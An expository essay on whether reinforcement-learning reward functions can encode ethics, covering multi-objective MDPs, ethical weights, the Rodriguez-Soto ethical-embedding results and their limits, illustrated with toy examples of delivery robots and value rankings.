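# Can a Reward Function Capture Ethical Considerations? Multi-Objective Decision Processes and Their Limits

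## Reward functions, multiple objectives and what it means to capture a consideration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to maximise a numerical reward defined by its designer. Some researchers hope to make agents behave ethically by writing moral values as reward functions and combining these with the reward for the agent's own task into one number for it to maximise. Can that number capture the ethical considerations behind it? An ethical consideration here is anything that counts morally for or against an act, such as a harm, a promise, a right or a person's need.

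The idea took this form about ten years ago, when Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed treating ethical decisions as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent has to discover one "true" ethical utility function. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks people propose for AI all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They granted that these frameworks can be written as utility functions, but argued that maximising a single expected utility handles the conflicts badly. They proposed instead to keep a list of utilities and choose between acts by a rule that need not be a weighted sum.

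Much of the work since then puts the ethics into the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, sorted the literature by the part of the learning system that each paper alters, and listed 22 papers under the reward function and eight under the policy. They also found that most papers do not state explicitly which ethics they aim to implement. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain the reasoning behind the trend, which is that moral good and evil are further goals of the user, so a reward function can express them like any other goal. They call this sensible but object that it leaves unclear when an agent's behaviour counts as moral.

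### A robot and a crowded square

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a door on the far side of a crowded town square. It can save time by going straight through the crowd.

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of states (where the robot is and where the people are), actions (move a little in some direction, or wait), the chances of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action, as does a *Markovian reward*. The choice of states already matters morally. If the designer records only the robot's position, no reward function on those states can distinguish hitting a person from crossing the same paving when it is empty.

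A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it leaves some choices to chance. The *return* of a run is the total reward the agent collects in it, and the *expected return* of a policy $\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

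Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a task that always ends, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards.

Suppose the robot gets 12 for delivering the parcel and −1 for every minute on the way. The route straight across takes two minutes and the route round the outside takes ten, so without discounting they are worth 10 and 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per minute they are worth 8.9 and about −1.9, and a robot that could get 0 by standing still would do that instead of going round. Designers often choose the discount factor for mathematical convenience, but it also reduces the weight given to later harms. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision in the tenth minute counts 39 per cent as much as one in the first.

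Nothing in this reward concerns the people in the square, so the robot goes straight through them.

### Two rewards instead of one

The obvious fix is to add a second reward, such as −1 for each person the robot jostles. An MDP whose reward has one number for each objective is a *multi-objective MDP*, or MOMDP. Each policy then has an expected return for each objective. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, let $\gamma = 1$ and suppose the robot has only four policies, all deterministic. The values are invented. The last three columns give the delivery value plus the people value times a weight $w$.

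| Policy | Delivery | People | Total, $w=0.5$ | Total, $w=1.5$ | Total, $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | −8 | 6 | −2 | −14 |
| Along the fringe | 5 | −4 | 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Zigzag | 4 | −5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −11 |
| Round the outside | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Zigzagging is slower than keeping to the fringe and jostles more people, so keeping to the fringe is better however one weighs parcels against pedestrians. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, which here contains the three policies other than zigzagging. The two rewards alone don't rank these three, because switching from one to another improves one objective and worsens the other.

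Reaching a verdict requires a further rule, usually *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) uses positive weights that sum to 1, but only the ratio between the weights affects the ranking, so a single number is enough for two objectives. When the second objective is a moral one, that number is the *ethical weight*, $w$ in the table. The robot goes straight across if $w$ is below 1 and goes round if it is above 1.

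It never takes the fringe. For the fringe to match the straight route, $5 - 4w$ must be at least $10 - 8w$, so $w$ must be at least 1.25. For it to match the outside route, $5 - 4w$ must be at least 2, so $w$ can be at most 0.75. No weight meets both conditions. The policies that are best for some weight form what the multi-objective literature calls the *convex hull* (geometers use the term a little differently), and the fringe route is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull. A designer might still reasonably want it, and could select it with a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as "be as quick as you can while jostling no more than five people on average". Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a mining company that can dig for one mineral at one site, another mineral at a second, or less of both at a third. An owner who wants to keep two sets of clients partly satisfied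 may choose the third site even though it wouldn't earn the most at any pair of prices.

If the robot in the example tosses a coin each morning to choose between the straight route and the outside one, its average values are 6 and −4, which dominates the fringe. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, random mixtures of policies on the hull do at least as well as any compromise below it. The gap between the front and the hull therefore matters only where randomising is unacceptable. They think it sometimes is, for example when a coin flip would decide a patient's treatment. They also object to treating the Pareto front as the definition of what is optimal, a definition that *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses. In their view, which policies are worth keeping depends on how somebody will eventually score them and on whether the agent may randomise.

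Weights let a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. Someone who thinks that no saving of time is worth knocking into people wants a *lexicographic order* instead. It ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, then the third to break any ties that remain, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. With people first, the ranking in the square, from best to worst, is outside, fringe, zigzag, straight. The delivery reward doesn't affect this ranking, because no two policies tie on people. It would matter if the robot found a quicker path that also touched nobody.

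### From the consideration to the behaviour

Between the thought "one shouldn't barge into people" and a robot that goes round lie three steps, and each can go wrong separately.

*Reward specification* is the step in which someone writes the consideration as a reward function. The reward above counts contacts. It gives no penalty when an old man jumps out of the robot's way and falls, and it gives the same penalty for a brushed sleeve as for a broken wrist. Better measurement would help with that, but the format of the reward function is a tighter limit. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with value labels, which get their meaning from "alignment functions" that score whole courses of behaviour by how well they accord with a value. It then keeps only those alignment functions that a list of rewards on single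 states and actions can reproduce. The paper describes this as a simplification, and it is a substantive one. If the robot promised at the gate to go round, a Markovian reward cannot distinguish breaking that promise from never having made it, unless the state includes a record of the promise. One can add the record, but histories are long, and including them in the state multiplies the number of states until the problem becomes too large to solve.

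*Scalarisation* combines the several rewards into one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a procedure for building ethical environments in which the designer first specifies individual and ethical rewards, then merges them through an "ethical embedding" that gives the ethical objective priority. In practice, this means finding a large enough ethical weight. The obvious danger is choosing the wrong weight, but a correct weight can also become wrong when a reward is rescaled. If a colleague changes the delivery reward to count seconds instead of minutes, every delivery value grows sixtyfold. At $w = 3$ the robot used to go round the crowd, but now the straight route totals 576 against 120 for the detour, so it goes through. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, regard this sensitivity to scale as a standing problem for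 combined moral rewards, because different moral objectives typically have no common unit. Asking people for the weights does not always work either. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new railway line that would spoil a beautiful view, where people may be able to choose between finished plans without knowing how many minutes of travel the view is worth.

*Optimisation* is the step in which a learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high total reward. The algorithm may settle on a mediocre policy because it never came across a better one. A thorough search may also find a policy that exploits a mistake in the specification which would otherwise have done no harm. For example, if the robot's contact sensors are all on its front bumper, a thorough search will eventually find that the robot can reverse through the crowd without penalty.

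### Four senses of "capture"

People who disagree about whether rewards can capture ethics often have different standards in mind. We can distinguish four, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to meet.

**(a) The best policy in one given environment is the ethical one.** If going round is the right thing to do in the square, any ethical weight above 1 meets this standard. The standard is almost too easy to meet, because any deterministic policy becomes the best one if the reward is 0 for each action that follows it and −1 for each action that departs from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the question "rather trivial" on this reading. Building such a reward also requires the designer to know what is right in every state before the learning starts. A result of this kind is therefore interesting only when the reward is simple enough to write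 without that knowledge.

**(b) The reward ranks all policies correctly.** Suppose the right ranking in the square is the lexicographic one with people first. At $w = 1.5$ the best policy is the right one, but going straight across (−2) ranks above zigzagging (−3.5), although it jostles eight people instead of five. At $w = 3$ all four policies are in the right order. (The theorems on what rewards can express address the harder question of whether any weight still works once the agent may mix policies at random.) Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of inferior policies matters in practice because a learner in a complex environment will usually not find the best policy and will settle for an inferior one. A robot at $w = 1.5$ that has discovered only the zigzag and the straight route will pick the straight one. Requiring the full order to be correct is safer because it is hard to say in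 advance which pairs of policies a learner will choose between, though it seems to be more than anybody needs, since no learner will ever choose between most pairs.

**(c) The ranking stays correct in other environments.** In a second square, building works leave the robot with $w = 3$ only two policies, going straight across or taking a way round that lasts forty minutes. Going round is now worth −28 and going straight across is still worth −14, so the robot that was considerate in the first square walks into eight people in the second. Perhaps it should, if the parcel contains insulin and somebody is waiting for it. But the state doesn't include the parcel's contents, and whoever set the weight was thinking of an eight-minute detour. Skalse and Abate draw the same distinction for instructions about what an agent must be *able* to do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.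 They call a reward "contingently equivalent" to such an instruction if the two rank policies alike in one particular environment, and "robustly equivalent" if they do so in every environment. Designers usually choose reinforcement learning because they don't know the environment in detail, so standard (c) is closer than (a) to what most people hope for.

**(d) The reward reflects the reasons why acts are right or wrong.** A second robot might have a designer who doesn't care about pedestrians but dislikes repainting, so its second reward is −1 for each scratch on its casing. If every jostle leaves exactly one scratch, each policy has the same value for both robots, and they behave identically. If jostles and scratches go together everywhere, the robots will behave identically in every environment. But only the penalty for jostling has anything to do with why barging into people is wrong.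 Knoks and Slavkovik give a human example in which two people make the same donation to Doctors Without Borders. The one who gives because people are dying gets things right, but the one who gives because most of the doctors have brown eyes does not.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, makes this point with another delivery robot, which has to cross a narrow bridge. One person is drowning in the river and another is standing in the robot's way, so hurrying to the rescue may push the second person into the water. What a reward-based robot does depends on the sizes of the penalties and bonuses, which can be set without anyone deciding which obligation comes first. Dargasz proposes that the robot learn explicit reasons and an explicit priority among them. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) takes the same approach.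 It uses a theory of reasons to determine which actions the agent may take, and a "moral judge" corrects that theory case by case.

Not everyone will accept (d) as a fair demand. A pedestrian who wants to cross the square unharmed has no obvious interest in why the robot keeps its distance, and if jostles and scratches always occurred together, its reasons would make no difference to what happens to her. But a padded bumper could prevent scratches without preventing jostles, and the two robots would then behave differently. Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that reasons matter even without such cases, because people want justifications from machines, often fuller ones than they would accept from each other. An agent trained only on reward and feedback can offer no more than "it maximized the reward", which would be true of both robots.

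## Writing a moral value as a reward: norms, praise and the ethical weight

In the town square, the penalty for jostling and its weight were both guesses. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) calculated the weight instead and proved that, under one assumption, the calculation always succeeds. In a longer account in 2022, the same group also addressed the penalty, using a fixed procedure to turn a moral value such as civility into a reward before computing the weight.

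They write for whoever designs the environment in which other people's agents learn. Mayoral-Macau (2025) explains in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* that if the environment gave the moral reward separately, an agent's owner could train it to give that reward little or no priority. A single combined reward prevents this, at least when owners train on the reward as supplied. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, likens the approach to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants. The thesis applies the approach to a survey chatbot whose own goal is to collect as much information as possible. The moral value is respect for the people who answer.

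### From a value to a reward

A moral value $v$ in this construction has a *deontic* part and an *evaluative* part. The deontic part is a finite set of norms $\mathcal{N}_v$, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges some action. The evaluative part is a function $E_v$ that gives each action a score from −1, if it strongly demotes the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. A prohibited action must have a negative score, and an obligatory action must have a score of at least 0.

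Norms alone are not enough, because some acts, such as giving to charity, are good without being anyone's duty. Philosophers call these acts *supererogatory*. A list of norms can only classify them as permitted, the same category as morally neutral acts.

The recipe then turns each part into a reward:

$$R_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a) = -(\text{number of norms that action } a \text{ violates in state } s)$$

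$$R_E(s,a) = \max(0, E_v(a)), \qquad R_v = R_{\mathcal{N}} + R_E$$

Doing something forbidden violates a norm, and so does failing to do something obligatory. Violating any norm subtracts 1 from the reward. Praiseworthy actions add their score, and all others add 0, including actions that are blameworthy but permitted, because the researchers did not want to restrict the agent any further. Negative scores therefore never affect the reward, so two forbidden actions with scores of −0.1 and −1 both subtract 1. Norms and praise have equal weight in the sum because the researchers read the ethics literature as treating them as equally important.

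An *ethical MOMDP* has this ethical reward alongside the agent's own reward $R_0$. Each policy has an expected return $V_0$ for the agent's own goal, $V_{\mathcal{N}}$ for norms and $V_E$ for praise. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy does better on norms and no other policy does better on praise. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also does best on the agent's own goal among the ethical policies. The agent must therefore do as much praiseworthy work as the environment allows, even when this sets back its own goal.

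### Why a large enough weight exists

The whole approach depends on the assumption that at least one ethical policy exists. The justification given is the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can demand ethical behaviour of an agent that is incapable of it.

Given the assumption, the 2022 account proves that every policy that maximises $R_v$ is ethical. Let $M_{\mathcal{N}}$ and $M_E$ be the highest returns any policy reaches on norms and on praise. No policy can have a sum $V_{\mathcal{N}} + V_E$ above $M_{\mathcal{N}} + M_E$. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that some policy reaches both maxima, which makes the highest sum exactly $M_{\mathcal{N}} + M_E$. A policy can reach that sum only by reaching both maxima.

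This result concerns an agent with no goal of its own. The researchers then combine the two rewards into $R_0 + w_e R_v$, where $w_e$ is the ethical weight, a step they call the *ethical embedding*. They prove that in any finite MDP that has an ethical policy, some weight is large enough to make every optimal policy ethical-optimal.

To see why, write $V_e$ for $V_{\mathcal{N}} + V_E$, mark the ethical-optimal policy with a star, and let $\rho$ be any unethical policy. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher total when

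$$w_e > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*} - V_e^{\rho}}$$

The right-hand side is how much $\rho$ gains on the agent's own goal per unit of ethical value it loses. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it makes every unethical deterministic policy suboptimal. Unethical stochastic policies are suboptimal too, because a stochastic policy can be optimal only if every action it mixes is already optimal. The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, not how the others are ranked.

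To find the weight, the algorithm computes the convex hull, then compares the policy with the highest ethical value to the next most ethical policy on the hull. In the town square these are the outside route (2, 0) and the straight one (10, −8), so the weight must exceed 8/8 = 1, as before. Without the hull, the weight could be set too low. The fringe route (5, −4) is more ethical than the straight one but lies off the hull, and comparing the outside route with it would give a threshold of 3/4. At a weight of 0.8, the robot would go straight through the crowd.

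The researchers look for the smallest weight that works, because they want to change the original environment as little as possible.

### The Public Civility Game

In the running example, two agents travel from home to work each day, and the one on the left finds garbage in its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if it hits them, or carry it to a bin, which is slower but safe. The moral value is civility, and its one norm prohibits hitting the other agent. Using the bin has a score of 1, and throwing the garbage aside without hitting anyone is permitted. For its own goal, the agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching work and −1 for every step before that.

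The 2021 paper pays 10 for using the bin and charges 10 for hitting the other agent. Three policies are on the hull:

| Policy | Own goal | Norms | Praise | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented: throw it, but never at anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical: use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

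The 2022 account uses the recipe above, so the bin earns 1 and a hit costs 1. The ethical policy is then worth 0.59 for the agent's own goal and 0.24 for ethics. The next most ethical policy is worth 1.43 and 0.12. The weight has to satisfy

$$0.59 + 0.24\,w_e > 1.43 + 0.12\,w_e, \quad\text{so}\quad w_e > \frac{0.84}{0.12} = 7$$

(The values 1.43 and 0.12 lie exactly halfway between the ethical and regimented policies, once one rescales the praise in the table. In this version the other agent stands still at the start half the time, so the policy probably uses the bin in half the runs. The threshold is the same either way.)

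The 2022 account derives a weight of 7.1 but then describes training with a weight of 0.71 and an ethical value that settles at 2.4. Both figures fit ethical rewards ten times larger, like those used in 2021. In a program, this slip would change the agent's behaviour. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a weight of 0.71, the unethical policy in the table totals 3.96, the regimented one 2.27 and the ethical one 0.76, so the agent would throw garbage at its neighbour. The scale of the ethical reward is arbitrary, because only the product of weight and reward matters (7 × 1, or 0.7 × 10). If one system has an ethical weight of 7 and another has 0.7, the weights alone don't show which system gives ethics higher priority.

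The threshold also depends on something that has even less to do with civility. The 2022 account uses a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.7$, and from this one can work out where the numbers come from. An agent that reaches work after $n$ steps gets

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + 20\gamma^n$$

which gives 4.67, 2.27 and 0.59 for three, four and five steps. Using the bin therefore costs one extra step compared with throwing the garbage aside, and the praise for it arrives with a discount of $0.7^4 = 0.24$. Dividing the cost of the extra step by the discounted praise gives a threshold of $1 + 20(1-\gamma)$. That is 7 at $\gamma = 0.7$, but 3 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Most of the weight of 7 thus offsets the agent's impatience to collect its 20 points.

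With the right weight, an ordinary learning algorithm finds the ethical policy. The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and improves the estimates by trial and error. The agent's returns settled at those of the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy in a small MDP if it trains for long enough. The guarantee of ethical behaviour requires a learner with this property, because the theorem covers only optimal policies.

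### Several values in order of rank

Driving involves more values than civility. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several moral values and tried it on a simulated car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement. They report that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order in which the designer ranks the values. An earlier workshop version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), sets out the assumptions and the algorithm.

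The designer supplies a *value system*, which is a set of values and a complete ranking of them. The agent's own goal joins the list as the value of achievement and may stand anywhere except first, since "the end doesn't justify the means". Each value gets its own reward function, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The ethical policy is the best one in the lexicographic order that this ranking gives. (Many philosophers doubt that moral values have a fixed ranking at all.)

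This definition removes the assumption of the earlier papers. Every finite MDP has a lexicographically best policy, so an "ethical" policy always exists. But a policy no longer has to be best on both norms and praise to count as "ethical". It only has to come first in the ranking, however much harm it does.

The existence proof works by induction on the number of values. With two values, the argument above for norms and the agent's own goal applies, so any weight above the largest ratio of gain to loss works. With three, the same argument first gives a weight that combines the lower two correctly. It then applies again to the top value and that combination, treated as a single reward. Each further value adds one more round.

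A small example in the workshop version has one state and four actions, with rewards for three values of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. The right choice is (4, 3, 8), which ties with (1, −2, 8) on the third value and beats it on the first. Weights of 10, 1 and 100 put all four actions in the right order, with totals of 843, 808, 253 and −46 from best to worst. Equal weights also put (4, 3, 8) first, but they put (1, −2, 8) last when it should be second. Either set of weights would be acceptable under the method, which only requires the right action to come first.

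Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose among the many sets of weights that work by using linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The constraints keep every weight positive, fix the weight of achievement at 1, and require the ethical policy to score higher than every other policy on the hull by a small margin. The program minimises the total reward the ethical policy earns, on the assumption that providing rewards uses some of the designer's resources.

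The car drives on a small grid with two pedestrians whose movements are partly random. Its achievement reward is 14 for arriving and −1 for each earlier step. It also gets −10 in comfort for driving over a bumpy patch and −10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. A policy that maximises only achievement scores 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety, because it avoids all bumpy patches and pedestrians. The program returns weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learns the ethical policy.

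Safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. With the weights applied, the car loses 5.5 points for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for driving over a bumpy patch. This does no harm on this map, because the car can avoid both and the ethical policy does. On another map, the same reward would make the car hit the pedestrian if it had to choose between the two, or if hitting somebody saved it six steps. The weights reflect only the incentives to misbehave on this particular map, so they don't measure how much safety matters compared with comfort.

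The linear program's objective does not favour weights that would correct this. The ethical policy scores 0 on comfort and safety, so its total is 6 whatever weights those values have, and minimising the total does not determine either weight. A designer could therefore raise the weight on safety to 100 without increasing the total. This would be an easy improvement, but it would still not protect the car on every map.

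Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the algorithm on artificial grid worlds with two to nine objectives and two to nine cells along each dimension, running each of the 64 combinations ten times. Half of the combinations took ten seconds or less, and 13 exceeded the ten-hour limit. At seven cells per dimension, the average time was about 6 seconds with four objectives, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and 4.8 hours with seven. Each added objective also adds a dimension to these worlds, so the number of states grows too, reaching about 820,000 with seven objectives. Computing the convex hull takes almost all of the time. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program take a few thousandths of a second, so a designer who changes the ranking can get new weights almost at once.

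### Larger worlds

The exact method reaches its limits sooner with several agents. One of the same group's test cases is a game in which agents gather apples to survive. Some gather more efficiently than others, and a donation box lets the efficient ones help the rest. The moral value in this game is beneficence. Mayoral-Macau recounts that the group had to shrink the game to a three-by-four grid with two agents to make the calculation possible.

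Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, avoid this limit by accepting an approximate solution that doesn't require the convex hull. They first train agents with a deep-learning algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first, which gives them a reference policy. They then search for an ethical weight, halving the range at each step, until agents trained on the combined reward behave as ethically as the reference. This worked on a version of the gathering game with more than $10^{64}$ states, in which each agent sees only part of the map.

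The method first computes an ethical policy, then finds a reward that leads an agent to learn it. This second step is needed because the intended user will receive only the combined reward and will use it to train a different agent with a different algorithm.

This approach gives up the earlier guarantee. The reference policy is now only an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a large enough weight exists, whereas the earlier papers proved it. By their definition, the method succeeds if at least one equilibrium of the new environment is ethical, even if others are not. They also found that too large a weight can keep the agents from learning their own task, so choosing an enormous one is not a safe option.

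A second attempt concerns driving with continuous control, where the car can turn the wheel and press the pedal by any amount. In *Safety embedding*, a report on work in progress, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid the search's repeated training runs, which had taken up about 86 per cent of the computation. They trained one car with an algorithm that puts safety first by adjusting the weight as it learns, and they kept the final weight, 5.7. This car drove at about 21 km/h, avoided crashes in 98.7 per cent of episodes and reached its goal just as often. They then trained a new car on the combined reward with that weight. The new car never crashed, but it drove at only about 7.5 km/h and always ran out of time before reaching its goal.

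The safety reward penalised driving below 20 km/h but gave bonuses for keeping to the centre of the lane and to the right-hand lane. At 10 km/h the penalty is 0.35 per step and the bonuses total up to 0.625, so a car can break the minimum-speed rule at every step and still receive a positive safety reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues think that the car got stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that beats all similar policies but is not the best overall. Their averages support this. If the penalty grows evenly as the speed falls, the slow car received roughly 0.09 of safety reward per step, against about 0.31 for the first car, so it did badly even by the reward it was trained on. The researchers plan to raise the penalty. The same reward worked better on a harder road, where a third car reached its goal in 98 per cent of episodes, although it ignored the right-hand lane entirely.

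Continuous control also removes the finiteness that the existence theorem depends on. Suppose a car can exceed a harmless speed by any amount $x$ between 0 and 1, gaining $x$ towards its own goal and causing an expected harm of $x^2$. The only ethical choice is $x = 0$. But for any weight $w_e$ of at least one half, the combined reward $x - w_e x^2$ is highest at $x = 1/(2w_e)$. A larger weight brings the car closer to the harmless speed, but no weight brings it all the way, because the gain $x$ always exceeds the weighted harm $w_e x^2$ when $x$ is positive and small enough.

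### What the guarantee covers

Even in a small finite world with a perfect learner, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will follow the norms and scores somebody wrote down. If a designer declared it praiseworthy to throw garbage at commuters, and no norm prohibited it, the same proof would show that the agent learns to do so, and that behavior would count as ethical under the paper's definitions.

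Another weakness appears when the norms and scores are sensible but no policy is best on both. For example, a robot in a nursing home might have a norm against taking residents' belongings and a score of 1 for giving somebody a treat. The robot has no treats of its own. It can leave everything alone and earn 0, or it can take a box of chocolates from one resident and share it between two others, which earns −1 for breaking the norm and 2 for the treats, a total of 1. The best possible return is 0 on norms and 2 on praise, and no policy achieves both, so the assumption that one can fails. The robot that maximises the ethical reward therefore steals the chocolates. Raising the ethical weight makes this worse, because it increases the difference in reward between stealing and leaving everything alone.

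Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar saw this danger. They keep norms and praise as separate rewards so that an agent can't pile up praiseworthy acts while disregarding norms. Yet their theorem gives both rewards the same weight, "without loss of generality". That holds as long as a fully ethical policy exists, but none exists in the nursing home. Weighting norms two and a half times as heavily as praise would stop this theft, but not a theft that treats three people. Ranking norms strictly above praise, as the later method allows, would stop every such theft.

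Ranking norms strictly above praise would also prevent many helpful actions. A robot that carries water to a thirsty patient has a tiny chance of bumping into somebody on the way, and a robot that stands still has none. Strictly speaking, then, no policy here is best on both norms and praise, and the same is true almost anywhere accidents can happen. Plain addition gives the sensible answer in this case, because the value of bringing the water outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of a penalty of 1. The strict ranking would keep the robot still and leave the patient thirsty. When no policy is best on both, somebody has to decide how much risk of wrongdoing a good deed can justify, and neither version of the method helps with that decision.

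The researchers exclude moral dilemmas as well, by assuming that the norms of a value never contradict each other. They borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's defence that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a person would. This may be right when the options are perfectly tied, but two consistent norms can still conflict in a particular situation, as two promises do when both fall due at the same hour. In most such conflicts one option is better, but a reward that subtracts 1 for each violation doesn't distinguish between breaking one norm and breaking the other. Rosen, Singh, Gelo and their co-authors built MoralityGym to test agents on these cases. Its 98 problems are modelled on the trolley dilemma, where saving some people means harming others. It represents moral norms as an ordered list of constraints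 and scores an agent's morality separately from its success at the task. Standard methods for safe reinforcement learning showed "key limitations" on it.

The 2022 account has a reasonable reply to these objections. It divides value alignment into an ethical problem, deciding which moral theory to build into a machine, and a technical problem, building it in so that the machine reliably follows it. The account addresses only the technical problem, so it shouldn't be blamed for faults in the moral theory it is given. It also defends its strict definition of ethical behaviour as necessary for proving anything at all, much as game theorists assume that players maximise their utility.

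The division is less clean than the reply suggests, because the recipe contains moral decisions. It gives theft and killing the same penalty, unless the designer lists the norm against killing several times under different names, and it lets one praiseworthy act offset one violation. As long as a fully blameless and fully praiseworthy policy exists, neither decision affects which policy is best, since that policy breaks no norm, whatever the penalties. The decisions start to matter in the nursing home, where a designer who thought she had left the moral theory open would find that adding rewards and penalties together had settled part of it.

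## Duties, permissions and reasons: what a number can say about an act

Adding rewards and penalties makes sense if acting rightly means maximising some total. Utilitarians think it means maximising total happiness. Many others think that breaking a promise or killing an innocent person can be wrong even when it leads to the best result, and that some good deeds are optional. If they are right, morality would seem not to be a quantity to maximise, and any reward function would seem to misrepresent it, though several philosophers have argued that the two views differ much less than they appear to.

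### Restating duties as rankings

*Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranking outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by happiness, but act-consequentialism doesn't specify a ranking. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to find a ranking that gives the same verdicts about which acts are right and wrong when combined with this rule. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method for doing this, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. The outcome of an act includes the act itself, so if promises matter, a broken promise makes an outcome worse. If breaking a promise is absolutely forbidden, the broken promise outweighs everything else in the ranking. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*,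 argues that one can restate any plausible non-consequentialist theory in this way.

The most mechanical version ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative. Like the reward of 0 for following a given policy and −1 for departing from it, this ranking has the drawback that one needs all the verdicts before one can write it down. Some philosophers don't mind this drawback. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, consequentialises his own theory only to apply decision theory to it. He starts from the verdicts in cases where the outcomes are certain, then uses the ranking to work out what to do when they are uncertain.

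Reward designers hope for something similar when they write rewards for the cases they understand and leave the rest to the algorithm. But a decision under risk depends on how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Verdicts about cases without risk only rank the outcomes, unless the original theory also includes degrees of wrongness, so someone still has to choose the size of the differences.

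### Whose killings, and when

Suppose the Mafia will kill five strangers unless a robot kills a sixth. If the robot's reward is −1 for every killing, whoever commits it, then it gets −1 for killing the sixth person and −5 for refraining, so it kills. If the reward is −1 only for the robot's own killings, it gets −1 for killing and 0 for refraining, so it refrains. The second reward fits the duty not to kill as most people who believe in it understand it. Philosophers call such a duty *agent-relative*, because it gives each agent a different aim, namely that *she* should not kill. *Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) argues that some versions of duty-based ethics have no agent-relative principles. Agent-relative duties pose no special difficulty for reward functions, because each agent can have its own reward function.

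Discounting creates another problem, because it makes the robot's choice depend on when the deaths occur. Suppose the robot has left a gas valve open by mistake, and after some delay the gas will kill two people. The robot can stop the leak only by pushing a bystander against the valve, which kills him at once. (The mistake must already have happened, since otherwise the robot could plan to avoid it.) The reward is −1 for each person the robot kills, given at the moment of death, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. With a delay of six steps, the discounted penalty for the two later deaths is 2 × 0.531 = 1.06, which is more than the penalty of 1 for killing the bystander, so the robot pushes him. With a delay of seven steps, the penalty for the later deaths is 2 × 0.478 = 0.96, so it doesn't. If five people were at risk, the robot would push him for delays of up to fifteen steps.

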